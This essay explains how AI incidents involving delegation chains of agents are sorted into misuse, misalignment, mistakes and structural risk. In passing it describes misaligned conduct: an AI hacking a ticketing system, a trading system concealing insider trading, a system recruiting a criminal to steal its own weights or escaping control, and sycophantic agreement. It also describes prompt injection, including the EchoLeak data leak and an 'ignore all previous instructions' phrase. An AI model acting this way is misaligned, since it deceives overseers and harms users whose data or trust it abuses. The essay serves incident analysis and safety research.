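# Classifying multi-agent AI incidents as misuse, misalignment, mistake or structural risk, and how far coders agree

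## Incident records, delegation chains and the four risk areas

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Several organisations collect such events in public databases and sort them by what went wrong, among other criteria. One set of labels, from the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These labels are easiest to apply when one person uses one system, and harder when that system passes part of the work to another.

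In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small furniture shop asks an AI assistant to get her overdue invoices paid by the end of the month. The assistant divides the job, gives a second AI system a list of names, and tells it to contact each debtor and obtain payment. The only address the second system finds for one customer is a general mailbox at the company where he works. It sends a message there stating how much he owes, and his manager reads it. The customer never dealt with either AI system, and the owner never wanted his employer to learn of the debt.

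Two careful readers classify the case differently, though both have understood the same account correctly. One calls it a mistake, because the second system had no information about who opened that mailbox. The other calls it a structural risk, because the request was reasonable, the assistant passed it on correctly, the second system followed its instructions, and the harm came from how these three steps combined.

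### Reports, records and the people who label them

An incident database holds short accounts of harmful events, each tied to published evidence, so that people can find earlier cases and look for patterns. The founders of the AI Incident Database had the American registers of aviation and road accidents in mind, and they list product developers, system architects, public relations managers and researchers among its users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, describes other uses that depend more on good labels: spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and estimating risks for insurance policies.

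Four databases matter most here.

- The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who build each entry from news stories, court filings and company disclosures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 of its incidents, and the paper's 2024 preprint put the number of reports behind them at more than 3,000.
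- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news media. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by cause (who or what acted, whether on purpose, and when) and by area of risk, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.
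- Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which a company runs, covers only AI agents; a rule engine classifies each entry and a human curator reviews the result.

All of this work depends on the distinction between an incident report and an incident record. A report is a source document, such as a newspaper article, a filing or a company's post-mortem. A record is the database's account of the event, which an editor or a program writes from one or more reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. A local paper covers the event, and a regulator later opens an investigation. The regulator's notice goes into the existing record rather than a new one. One record in that database, on a cyber-espionage campaign that used the coding agent Claude Code, includes 34 reports.

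Anyone who labels incidents from the records alone is therefore working from a summary. Atherton and McGregor ask for a description of about 500 characters, which leaves little room to explain who told whom to do what. They also remind editors that the database records allegations and does not rule on them. The wording of a summary can also determine which label a coder chooses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary in which the agent "mistakenly deleted" a company's data after misreading a routine task. A coder who reads only that sentence will probably choose "mistake", whether or not the underlying reports support that label.

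A coder is the person or model that assigns labels to incidents. Coders apply a codebook, a written set of definitions and decision rules meant to lead two coders working independently to the same label. Atherton and McGregor's guide, for example, contains definitions, worked boundary cases and tests, such as whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Atherton and McGregor describe their rules as defaults that an editor may depart from for good reason.

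The guide offers misuse, failure and security as three overlapping ways of looking at an incident. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because, according to Sidhu and colleagues, it assumes that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently. Few people make the database's basic editorial decisions. It lists two incident editors, and its leaderboard credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while the next named contributor has 93. One person's habits can make a database consistent even if nobody has checked whether a second person would make the same decisions.

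### Agents and delegation chains

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a company database, and then acts on the results. Incident databases define agents differently. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for evidence that the system carried out several consequential steps using tools, permissions or delegated authority. They do not treat access to tools as sufficient or a product's marketing name as evidence. Enkrypt AI's registry uses a broader definition that can include self-driving cars, while the AI Incident Database has a separate class for automated driving. Counts of "agent incidents" from the two sources are therefore not directly comparable.

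When an agent divides a task and hands out the parts, it is an orchestrator. An agent that receives a part is a sub-agent. The delegation chain is the sequence of people and agents through which an instruction passes before someone or something acts on it, and each person or agent in that sequence is a link. In its simplest form:

**person → orchestrator → sub-agent → action → harmed party**

The first three are links. The action and the harmed party stand at the end of the chain and are not part of it. To describe a link properly, a coder needs the instruction it received and the authority it held, since a link with no power to send messages cannot send a bad one. The shop's chain looks like this:

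| Link | Instruction received | Authority held |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner (person) | None; she starts the chain | Controls the business and its accounts |
| Assistant (orchestrator) | Get the overdue invoices paid by the end of the month | May read the accounts and start other agents |
| Second system (sub-agent) | Contact each debtor on this list and obtain payment | May search the web and send email in the shop's name |

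This layout shows a gap between the first and third rows. The owner would never have agreed to sending a letter to a customer's employer, but she did not think to forbid it, and the instruction that reached the sub-agent did not rule it out.

Real chains are often messier than this. An orchestrator may start many sub-agents at once, or a person may approve one step partway through. Text from outside the chain can also act as an instruction. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention agents that leak private information after a prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in material the agent reads. They conclude that existing incident reporting is not enough to understand such incidents.

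### Where the four risk areas come from

The four labels date from April 2025, when Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind proposed to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. By severe harm they meant "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", which is a long way from an embarrassing letter about a sofa. In plain words, the areas are:

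- Misuse: a user deliberately gets an AI system to do harm that its developer did not want.
- Misalignment: an AI system does harm that it knows its developer did not want.
- Mistakes: an AI system does harm without knowing that its output would lead there.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dealings among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

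The paper's own definitions are more exacting, above all about what it means for an AI system to "know" something.

Shah and colleagues devised the four areas to group routes to harm that call for similar defences, not to label incidents in a database. Overlap between areas matters little for that purpose. They give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer can guard against this by combining the defences against misuse and misalignment. They state that the four areas are "not a categorization" and that some events fit several areas while others may fit none. By their account, then, the areas can't be relied on to supply a database with one label for each incident.

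The labels can still be useful for everyday incidents. Shah and colleagues describe the areas as applying to harms from AI in general, because they define them by abstract features, such as who had bad intent, and not by the scale of the damage. However, they devote most of the paper to misuse and misalignment, and put mistakes and structural risks out of scope after a short treatment of each. The readers of the shop case disagree over those last two labels, so the paper gives them the least guidance where they need it. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, DeepMind's post announcing the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) also called the third area "accidents" instead of "mistakes".

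### The older split and the objection to it

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the field's established division of AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines, restrictions and punishment, although the causal chain is often much longer and offers other places to intervene.

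Their alternative turns on a counterfactual. From the misuse perspective, one asks what would have happened had a malicious individual had other motives or less access. From the accident perspective, one asks about a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to situations where changing any single actor leaves the risk about where it was, and compared them to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical illustration was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on and widen a war, though the railways worked as designed. (They acknowledged that historians still dispute this.)

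Their AI example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

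Allan Dafoe co-wrote both the 2019 essay and the DeepMind paper, and their categories are similar. DeepMind's definition of structural risk keeps the essay's counterfactual about changing a single actor. The old "accident" category has in effect been split into misalignment and mistake, depending on whether the AI system knew what it was doing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accident, so the Uber crash could be an accident and also have structural causes. When "structural" is instead one option in a list, a coder who can record only one category has to choose between them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the essay, treats structural risk as overlapping with accident and misuse, and notes that defining it as a separate category makes its boundaries vague.

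The two readers of the shop case disagree in the same way. The first can argue that the label can't be structural, because one extra sentence from the assistant, "write only to the customer", would have prevented the harm. The second can reply that the next chain will be missing some other sentence, because people and agents both leave out what seems obvious to them. Both claims are plausible, but the first reader has the stronger argument about this incident, since under the definition a harm isn't structural if changing one party would have prevented it. The second reader's point concerns a class of incidents, and a database that files events one at a time has no obvious place to record it.

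### What follows from a label

Each label suggests who should act and what they should fix. Shah and colleagues address misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors through security, monitoring and limits on access. For misalignment, they propose better training and oversight of the model, with added controls in case the training fails. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, staged release, or checking each action before it takes effect. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer cannot create alone.

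Labels also have implications for blame, which don't always match their wording. In a discussion under the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" sounds closer to meaning that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

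If coders classify the shop's case as misuse, the assistant's provider has a reason to suspend the owner's account, which would be unjust on the facts given. If they classify it as misalignment, the developer should look at how it trained the model. If they classify it as a mistake, it needs a simpler fix, perhaps a rule that the sub-agent must confirm whose mailbox it has found before it mentions money. If they classify it as a structural risk, nobody involved has a particular job to do, and the problem isn't fixed until a trade body or a regulator decides what agents may tell strangers on a client's behalf.

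## What each of the four definitions asks a coder to establish

Shah and colleagues define each of the four areas at least twice, briefly in the paper's extended abstract and at more length in its chapter on risk areas. The versions mostly agree, but where they differ, an incident can meet one definition and not the other. A coder therefore has to know which wording she is applying before she turns it into yes-or-no questions.

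### Misuse

In the extended abstract, misuse means that a user "intentionally instructs" the AI system to do something harmful that its developer does not want. The longer version has "uses" in place of "instructs", and so covers people who modify or deploy a system as well as those who ask it for something. The authors' example is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. A coder has three things to establish:

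- Did a user direct the system to do what it did? An account, a prompt or a log entry can tie a person to the instruction.
- Did that user want harm to result? The wording of the prompt is the best evidence, and the user's earlier conversations with the system may help.
- Was the use against the developer's wishes? A published usage policy normally answers this, and so does a refusal that the user had to get round.

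Companies hold most of this evidence. Shah and colleagues say that software for detecting misuse could use the prompt, the model's first response, earlier exchanges and background information about the user. A news story may quote a line or two from one of these sources.

A codebook should rule out a loose reading of the short definition of misuse. The owner of the furniture shop intentionally told her assistant to collect the invoices, and what followed caused harm, so a coder who read the definition literally could call the incident misuse. The longer definition excludes this case because she did not use the assistant in order to cause harm.

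The word "user" is harder to define. A chatbot's user is the person typing. A sub-agent gets its instructions from an orchestrator, so its user could be the orchestrator or the person at the start of the chain. The extended abstract refers at one point to a human who deliberately uses the system, which suggests that the user is the person. An example in a podcast interview on the paper, AXRP's *45* (2025), supports the other reading. The host, Daniel Filan, described an AI system that asks another for information to help it do something bad. He called the first system misaligned and the second misused, and said he believed the paper contained such an example. Samuel Albanie, one of the paper's authors, replied that dangerous requests between AI systems were outside the paper's scope.

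On Filan's reading, the event is both misuse and misalignment, and the label a coder records depends on which step in the chain of events she looks at. If only humans can be users, nobody misused the second system, and the harm results from the first system's misalignment.

Delegation also hides intent. Shah and colleagues mention that a bad actor can get past a model's defences by splitting a harmful request into many queries that look harmless one at a time. An orchestrator splits up every request as part of its normal operation, so the sub-agents' instructions may look innocent even when the person who made the request wanted harm. A coder who sees only the last handoff will miss that intent. A coder could also wrongly infer harmful intent from an alarming instruction to a sub-agent, because the instruction may contain words that no person chose.

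Prompt injection raises the question of whether an outsider can count as a user, because the person who wrote the hidden command may have no account with the service and may never have spoken to the agent. Shah and colleagues discuss prompt injection among jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model past its safety training. Their example is a prompt that tells the model to ignore all its previous instructions. Someone who types that prompt is a user in the ordinary sense, but a stranger who leaves it on a web page for somebody else's agent to find is not. In the stranger's case, the agent's actual user meant no harm, so on a strict reading this isn't misuse.

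The wider reading, in which "user" includes outsiders, has more support. The authors write that defences against misuse must stop people who steal a model's weights, and a thief isn't a customer either. They say their definition is similar to an earlier one of "malicious use", which includes compromising an AI system to undermine someone's security. They also separate misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, and in a prompt injection that actor is a human. A coder can therefore reasonably classify planted instructions as misuse, but her codebook has to specify that "user" includes outsiders, because the definition doesn't.

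The term "developer" has a similar problem. A chain can contain models from several companies with different usage policies, plus a product that another company built on them. The definition refers to one developer but gives no rule for choosing which company that is.

### Misalignment

The extended abstract defines a misaligned system as one that "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. A footnote explains that "knowingly" is meant very broadly. It covers a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, a model that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good, and a model that does harm without trying to hide it.

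The chapter on risk areas makes this more precise by defining misalignment in terms of reasons rather than knowledge. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* of which its designers would disapprove. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could, at least in principle, predict, so it must lie in the model, its training, or both. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the factor, even if the model cannot put it into words. An *extrinsic reason* is something in the system's surroundings that the system had no access to.

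Two of the paper's examples show the difference. In the first, a system that helps decide on loans rejects a disproportionate number of applicants from minority groups. A possible intrinsic reason is that part of the model changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. In the second, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and the system was not told. The harm depends on a fact outside the system, so the paper classes it as a mistake.

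The paper's test classifies a biased loan model as misalignment because the factor that drives the bad decisions is inside the model. "Knowingly" here does not require the model to be aware that anyone is being harmed. A coder who takes the word in its everyday sense might classify the case as a mistake, because nobody meant the model to discriminate and it was unaware that it was doing so.

Shah and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model commented on an argument after the user had said whether he liked it, and the model's verdict agreed with the user's 80% of the time. They suggest that human raters had given better feedback to answers that matched their own views. Another of their examples is a hypothetical stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when someone catches it. Such a system might come to believe sincerely that its trades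 were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting what it had done. An agent's own explanation after an incident, which news stories often quote, therefore proves little, because an agent can sincerely deny bad intent and still be misaligned in this sense.

The coder mainly has to establish whether the reason for the harmful output was in the model or its training. The exact input would help, because the harm is unlikely to be extrinsic if that input included the fact that made the output harmful. Repeated runs on the same input would show whether the behaviour is a stable tendency. It would also help to know what the developer rewarded in training and to inspect the model's internals.

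According to Shah and colleagues, "examining the model is sufficient to assess misalignment" for a specific input, while the other three areas require examining the wider setting in which people use the model. They trace misalignment to two sources, both properties of the system itself. Either the training signal was flawed, or the model learned an unintended goal that fit the training data but diverged from the intended goal in new situations.

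That helps a developer, who has the model. A coder working from a news story has some account of the wider setting but no model to examine, and the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model before the report reaches the database. Even full access might not settle the matter. In April 2025 the authors described interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, as too immature to check for systems that only appear aligned. For most records, then, "misalignment" is an inference from behaviour, and a coder should mark it as one.

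A coder also needs to know whose disapproval counts. The paper's abstract refers to the developer's intent, its definition of intrinsic reasons refers to what the "system designers" would endorse, and a later chapter on oversight refers to the "designer/user". Suppose an agent ignores a user's explicit restriction on a point that its developer never considered. Under the last wording, the user's objection is enough. Under the other two, the coder has to take the further step of arguing that the developer wanted users' restrictions to hold, which is probably true.

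Shorter accounts of the paper leave out the knowledge condition. In the announcement by Dragan and colleagues, misalignment means pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Their example is an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and might hack into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) describes misalignment as an action that the AI's programmers didn't intend. By that standard the funeral joke is also misalignment, since no programmer intended it. Two coders who learned the labels from different summaries could disagree about a large share of incidents even if both had read their summaries correctly.

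### Mistakes

A mistake occurs when the system produces "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" and did not know that they would lead to harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. Shah and colleagues add conditions that separate mistakes from each of the other areas:

- The harm had no intrinsic reason behind it, or it would be misalignment.
- The user neither asked for the harmful consequences nor intended them, or it would be misuse.
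- The sequence of outputs was short, or it would be a structural risk.

"Short" means that the wider social and technical context stays roughly constant while the system produces its outputs. The definition gives no number of outputs or minutes. An orchestrator that sends 4,000 messages in a minute could qualify, while an agent that sends one message a week for two years might not. The relevant evidence is timestamps and any sign that the people around the system changed what they were doing during that period.

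Some of the paper's examples are straightforward cases of a system not having a fact that existed. In one, an agent that runs a power grid lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. In another, a hospital's AI system makes a poor decision because it has access only to digital records, while medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth.

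In another example, which fits the definition less easily, AI systems have taken sarcastic content for serious advice, and one suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. The system had the text but couldn't recognise the joke. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. But a missing capability is a property of the model, much as a bias is, and it isn't obvious why only one of them should count as intrinsic. A coder can check for missing information by reading what the agent received, but she can identify a missing capability only if she knows what the same model does in comparable cases, which incident reports rarely cover.

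The most useful passage for delegation chains is about methods that repeatedly break a problem into smaller parts. Shah and colleagues observe that an AI system working on a deeply nested subproblem may lack information about the goals, wishes and constraints that set the priorities for the whole task, and may produce a worse solution as a result. A system that assembles the partial solutions may also lack information about how they were produced, and may use them inappropriately. Shah and colleagues compare this to the *Challenger* disaster, where upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough.

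"Mistake" fits the furniture shop's sub-agent quite well, since its instructions contained nothing about what the owner would have found embarrassing. The evidence for this label would be the text of the handoff, which shows what information the orchestrator passed to the sub-agent and what it left out.

A strict coder might still dispute the label. A model trained on large amounts of text has probably learned that several people may read a company's general mailbox, and if it could in principle have predicted the problem, the coder may say that the reason was intrinsic. This difficulty grows with capability, because the more a model has learned, the fewer harms it is strictly unable to predict. The same letter could therefore count as a mistake if a weak model sends it and as misalignment if a strong one does.

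The phrase "the AI system" can also refer to the sub-agent alone or to the whole arrangement of orchestrator and sub-agents. Suppose an orchestrator reads a warning in a customer's file but leaves it out of the handoff, and the sub-agent then acts against the warning. Coders who assess each agent separately will find that the sub-agent lacked the warning and will turn to the orchestrator's omission, while coders who treat the arrangement as one system will find that it had the warning and acted against it. The paper supports either reading, so a codebook has to specify which one to use.

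### Structural risks

In the extended abstract, structural risks are harms that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no single change to a person's behaviour or to one system's alignment or safety controls would have prevented. In the longer chapter, they are harms that no human or AI system intends, and whose causes extend over such a long period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them.

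The first definition depends on a counterfactual, and the second on speed and intent. They are probably not meant as rivals. The chapter distinguishes structural risks from misuse and misalignment by their absence of intent, and from mistakes by their slowness. Its examples include people who lose their sense of achievement as machines do more of their work, and AI systems that gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. Such changes take years and no single person could stop them, so they meet both definitions.

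Agents that act on one another's outputs can do harm much faster. In a hypothetical case, twelve hospitals each use an agent to buy saline from several suppliers. One hospital places an unusually large order. The other agents detect that stocks are falling and order extra, which lowers stocks further. Within ten minutes, the suppliers have nothing left for small clinics that order by telephone. Each order was sensible given the information the agent had. A more cautious agent at any one hospital would have changed little, and an order limit at one supplier would have sent the buyers to another. The harm meets the counterfactual definition but fails the test of slowness, because nobody had time to counteract it.

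It doesn't fit the definition of a mistake either. No single agent produced a short sequence of outputs that directly emptied the shelves. The two definitions of structural risk sort cases like this:

| | One change would have prevented the harm | No single change would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | An agent unknowingly files expenses under the wrong tax code for eight months: structural only by the test of slowness and intent | AI systems gradually take over political responsibilities: structural by both definitions |
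| **Fast** | An agent overloads a power line that needed maintenance: structural by neither definition, and a mistake | Hospital agents empty the suppliers in ten minutes: structural only by the counterfactual |

The counterfactual is the better test for incident records. It is closer to the idea that Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced, and their essay doesn't require the causes to be slow. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues themselves class most failures to align many AI systems with many people as structural risks, without mentioning time. Other work also leaves speed out. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey, puts cascading failures across connected infrastructure under "systemic" risk. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists compounding failures and the diffusion of accountability among the problems that interacting AI systems create.

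But the counterfactual needs limits. If any change counts, almost no delegation chain is structural, because the person who started it could always have chosen not to. The saline case would also not count as structural if there were a single supplier, because that supplier's order limit would have prevented the shortage. A coder needs to consider only changes that a party could reasonably have made with what it knew at the time, and the definition doesn't include this restriction.

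Taken literally, the test can also be too broad. If two sub-agents independently email the same confidential list to the same outsider, correcting only one of them would not prevent the harm, but the case looks more like two mistakes than a structural risk. The other part of the definition excludes it, because that part requires the harm to arise from dynamics among the parties, and these two sub-agents did not affect each other. To apply either part, a coder needs the whole chain of events and some account of how one party's action changed what the next one did.

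The paper's overview diagram gives another version of the structural definition, in which "no single agent is at fault", and Axios repeats it in similar words. Being at fault differs from being able to prevent the harm. If two people are careless and either could have prevented the harm alone, both may be at fault. The case isn't structural under the counterfactual test, but a coder working from the diagram might decide that it is, because the fault doesn't lie with a single party.

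### Gaps and overlaps

Planted instructions fall outside misuse if "user" keeps its ordinary meaning, and fast cascades fall outside structural risk if that definition requires slowness. Reckless delegation is another gap, as when someone gives an agent full access to a company's systems, knowing that this is dangerous but hoping nothing goes wrong.

That person did not intend harm, so the incident isn't misuse. It isn't structural, because the harm would not have happened if the person had behaved differently. If the agent didn't know what would follow, the incident fits the definition of a mistake, but that definition refers to the AI system's ignorance and leaves out the person's carelessness. The record then makes the harm look like the agent's error alone.

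David Krueger raised this objection to the older pair of categories in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He expected AI developers to deploy systems negligently, and thought that "accident" makes an obvious risk sound unpredictable and "misuse" suggests a villain. In the discussion, Seb Farquhar agreed that harms from negligence would fall between the two categories, and Rohin Shah argued that people do blame companies for accidents. Farquhar later co-wrote the DeepMind paper, which still gives negligence no area of its own. Whether or not Shah is right about blame, someone who searches a database for careless delegation will find those cases mixed in with wrong tax codes and overloaded power lines.

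Misuse and misalignment overlap in more cases than the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal. Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that an event meets both definitions when a user gets a model to do something bad and the model knows that it is bad. Albanie accepted this. Many successful jailbreaks could qualify, since the model may well "know", in the paper's broad sense, that its developer forbids the answer. Filan's summary avoided the overlap by counting harm as misalignment only if nobody else got the model to do it. That rule would be workable, but it isn't part of the paper's definition.

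A single event can also involve several risk areas in sequence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions scenarios in which misuse enables misalignment, or systemic pressures amplify an individual failure. If the coder can assign only one label, the choice depends on which stage they consider most important.

### How far the authors' defence goes

Shah and colleagues allow for these overlaps, presenting the areas as neither exclusive nor exhaustive. Albanie repeated this in the AXRP interview, where he said that the areas leave out the possible suffering of AI systems and that their main benefit is to organise mitigations. Many delegation chains fit a case that he said the paper doesn't explicitly handle, in which harm builds up piecemeal across many actors, perhaps with AI systems from different developers.

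The first *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, has a category for loss of control. Shah and colleagues split it across three areas. They treat it as misuse if someone deliberately brings it about, because they expect the right defences to resemble those against terrorists who want AI's help in building weapons. They treat it as misalignment if an AI system escapes control without anyone wanting it to, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over control. This split makes sense for a developer deciding what to build, but a database that grouped incidents by outcome would keep the three cases together, since the outcome may be the same in each.

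The complaint that the areas sort records badly therefore applies mostly to databases that let coders choose only one area. Letting coders apply several labels would resolve much of the overlap, and an "other" option would cover some of the cases that fit nowhere.

One remaining problem is that the paper defines structural risk in two ways. Letting coders apply all four labels doesn't solve this, because they still have to decide whether the saline shortage counts as structural risk, and the two definitions give opposite answers.

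The other problem is that some of the areas exclude each other. If a single output of a single system causes harm for an intrinsic reason, that harm cannot be a mistake, because Shah and colleagues define mistakes by the absence of such a reason. A coder who labels that output both misalignment and mistake contradicts herself, unless she means only that she cannot tell which is right. To choose, she would need to know what was happening inside the model, and incident reports seldom include that.

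## Reconstructing the chain from a public report

Before applying these definitions, a coder has to reconstruct the delegation chain from news stories. She decides which events belong to the same incident, checks that an AI system contributed to the harm, lists the links in the chain and marks any gaps. Any of these steps can make a particular label more or less likely.

### One incident or three

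Suppose the furniture shop's second system had written to three customers' workplaces in one afternoon. One request would have led to all three letters, but each letter would have embarrassed a different person. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems. The AI Incident Database has working rules for them, which Atherton and McGregor revised in October 2026.

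Under those rules the afternoon would probably be one incident. Atherton and McGregor allow a single record for a coordinated campaign if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective, and the three letters come close to that. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate records where sources independently document distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms and the split would help people find the cases. Both kinds of record can exist at once. If one customer lost his job over the letter and a newspaper covered his dismissal, an editor could give him his own record and link it to the record of the whole afternoon. But editors shouldn't create a record for every post or transaction in a campaign.

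If another shop used the same assistant a month later and it made the same error, that would be a variant, meaning a distinct incident involving the same system, with substantially similar causes and harms. When nobody knows which system one of the shops used, or when the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor prefer a looser "related incident" link. Variants are useful because one widely used system can fail many people in nearly the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of popular language models, where even a low rate of false answers can affect thousands of users. It leaves open whether the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud, is one incident or a separate incident for each family.

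Other databases count incidents differently. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe the rules for the registry that Enkrypt AI hosts. They started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. A campaign gets one record however many victims it has. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of whether anyone was harmed. Percentages from the registry are therefore shares of records, not of people harmed.

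The choice of unit also affects the label. If the three letters are recorded separately, each looks like an isolated mistake about one mailbox. A single record shows that the same handoff produced all three, so the coder is more likely to ask what the assistant left out of it. The effect is stronger in the saline shortage. Separate records for each small clinic would describe a supplier that ran out of stock, and might omit the hospital agents' reactions to one another, which are the only evidence for the label "structural". A coder should therefore fix the unit and write it down before she thinks about labels. Otherwise she can, without noticing, pick the unit that fits her preferred label.

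### Whether AI contributed to the harm

Atherton and McGregor call an AI system "implicated" when it played an important role in the events that led to the harm. An editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". Delegated authority matters for agents because a sub-agent may do nothing unusual with an email account and still be implicated, if the harm depended on somebody having given it the account. If a company's AI programme exposes staff data through an ordinary fault in access controls, the test excludes the incident, because AI was the purpose of the programme but had no part in the leak.

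For a delegation chain, the test settles little beyond whether the incident belongs in the database. Nobody would have written to the customer's workplace if the shop's owner had made no request, if the assistant had telephoned the customer itself instead of delegating the job, if the second system had stopped when it found only a general mailbox, or if that system had lacked permission to send email. Every link passes the test, so a coder can't use it to choose which one to label. Atherton and McGregor don't claim that a coder can. They say that an implicated system need not be the sole or main cause, and that responsibility may be spread over developers, deployers, operators and users.

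In some chains, no single link is necessary for the harm. When two sub-agents independently send the same confidential list to the same outsider, removing either one would not prevent the harm, so a coder has to ask whether removing both would. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system allows this, because a system can include several tools, a workflow and even the human operators. But a coder who admits a case by treating the whole arrangement as one system still has to decide whose knowledge counts when applying DeepMind's labels.

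The answer to any but-for question is partly a guess, since nobody can rerun the incident without the agent. *Lessons for Editors* calls it a counterfactual whose answer may be unattainable. Kumar and colleagues add a field for AI's role, which records whether the agent acted, someone attacked the AI system, or a person acted on its output. Although their registry was designed for agents, they flag 113 of its 487 records, nearly a quarter, as debatable on this point.

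Atherton and McGregor count a chain stopped in time as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome. If the shop's owner happens to glance at the outbox and deletes the letter, that probably qualifies. If the assistant's own filter blocks the letter, it usually doesn't, because a built-in safeguard worked. An approval step that the product requires of the owner is less clear, because the "system" can include its human operators. However editors classify that step, the database will contain few chains in which the agents' own checks worked.

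### Listing the links

Besides each link's instruction and authority, a coder needs to know what information the link had and what action it took. The available information is especially important for telling a mistake from misalignment, and it is usually the hardest item to fill in. On authority, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to describe what the agent did with its powers, such as deleting files or sending messages. This works well for a summary, but it covers only the authority that the agent exercised. An agent that deleted one folder may have been able to delete the whole server.

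EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how far public sources go. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Kumar and colleagues record no documented harm to a customer, so the AI Incident Database would normally file it as an "issue", its term for a hazard that has not yet led to an incident. The chain is short, and Ezell and colleagues use it as their case study:

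| Link | Instruction received | Authority held | Information available | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (outside the chain) | None | Can send the user an email | Knows what the email conceals | Sends it |
| Copilot's user | None | Can use Copilot with private data | Doesn't know about the hidden commands | Asks Copilot an ordinary question |
| Copilot | The user's question, and the commands in the email | Can read the inbox and private data | The email; how Microsoft's software filtered or marked it is not public | Reveals private data; the steps in between are not public |

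Ezell and colleagues give two possible explanations for Copilot's behaviour. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. In DeepMind's terms, the first explanation suggests a mistake and the second misalignment, but the table is the same in both cases. (If "user" includes outsiders, a real attack of this kind would also be misuse.) The best evidence for either explanation would be the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while it works towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues note that these traces don't always match the reasoning behind the output, so even a trace might not settle the question.

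### Marking what is missing

Ezell and colleagues sort what an investigator needs into three groups:

- *Activity logs* contain the prompts, the pages and emails that the agent read, its reasoning traces and its actions, with timestamps.
- *System details* include the exact version of the model, its settings, its documentation and a log of recent changes. For serious cases they also include access to the system itself, so that investigators can rerun the event.
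- *Information about tools* covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, who supplied the passwords, and what state the tool was in before and after.

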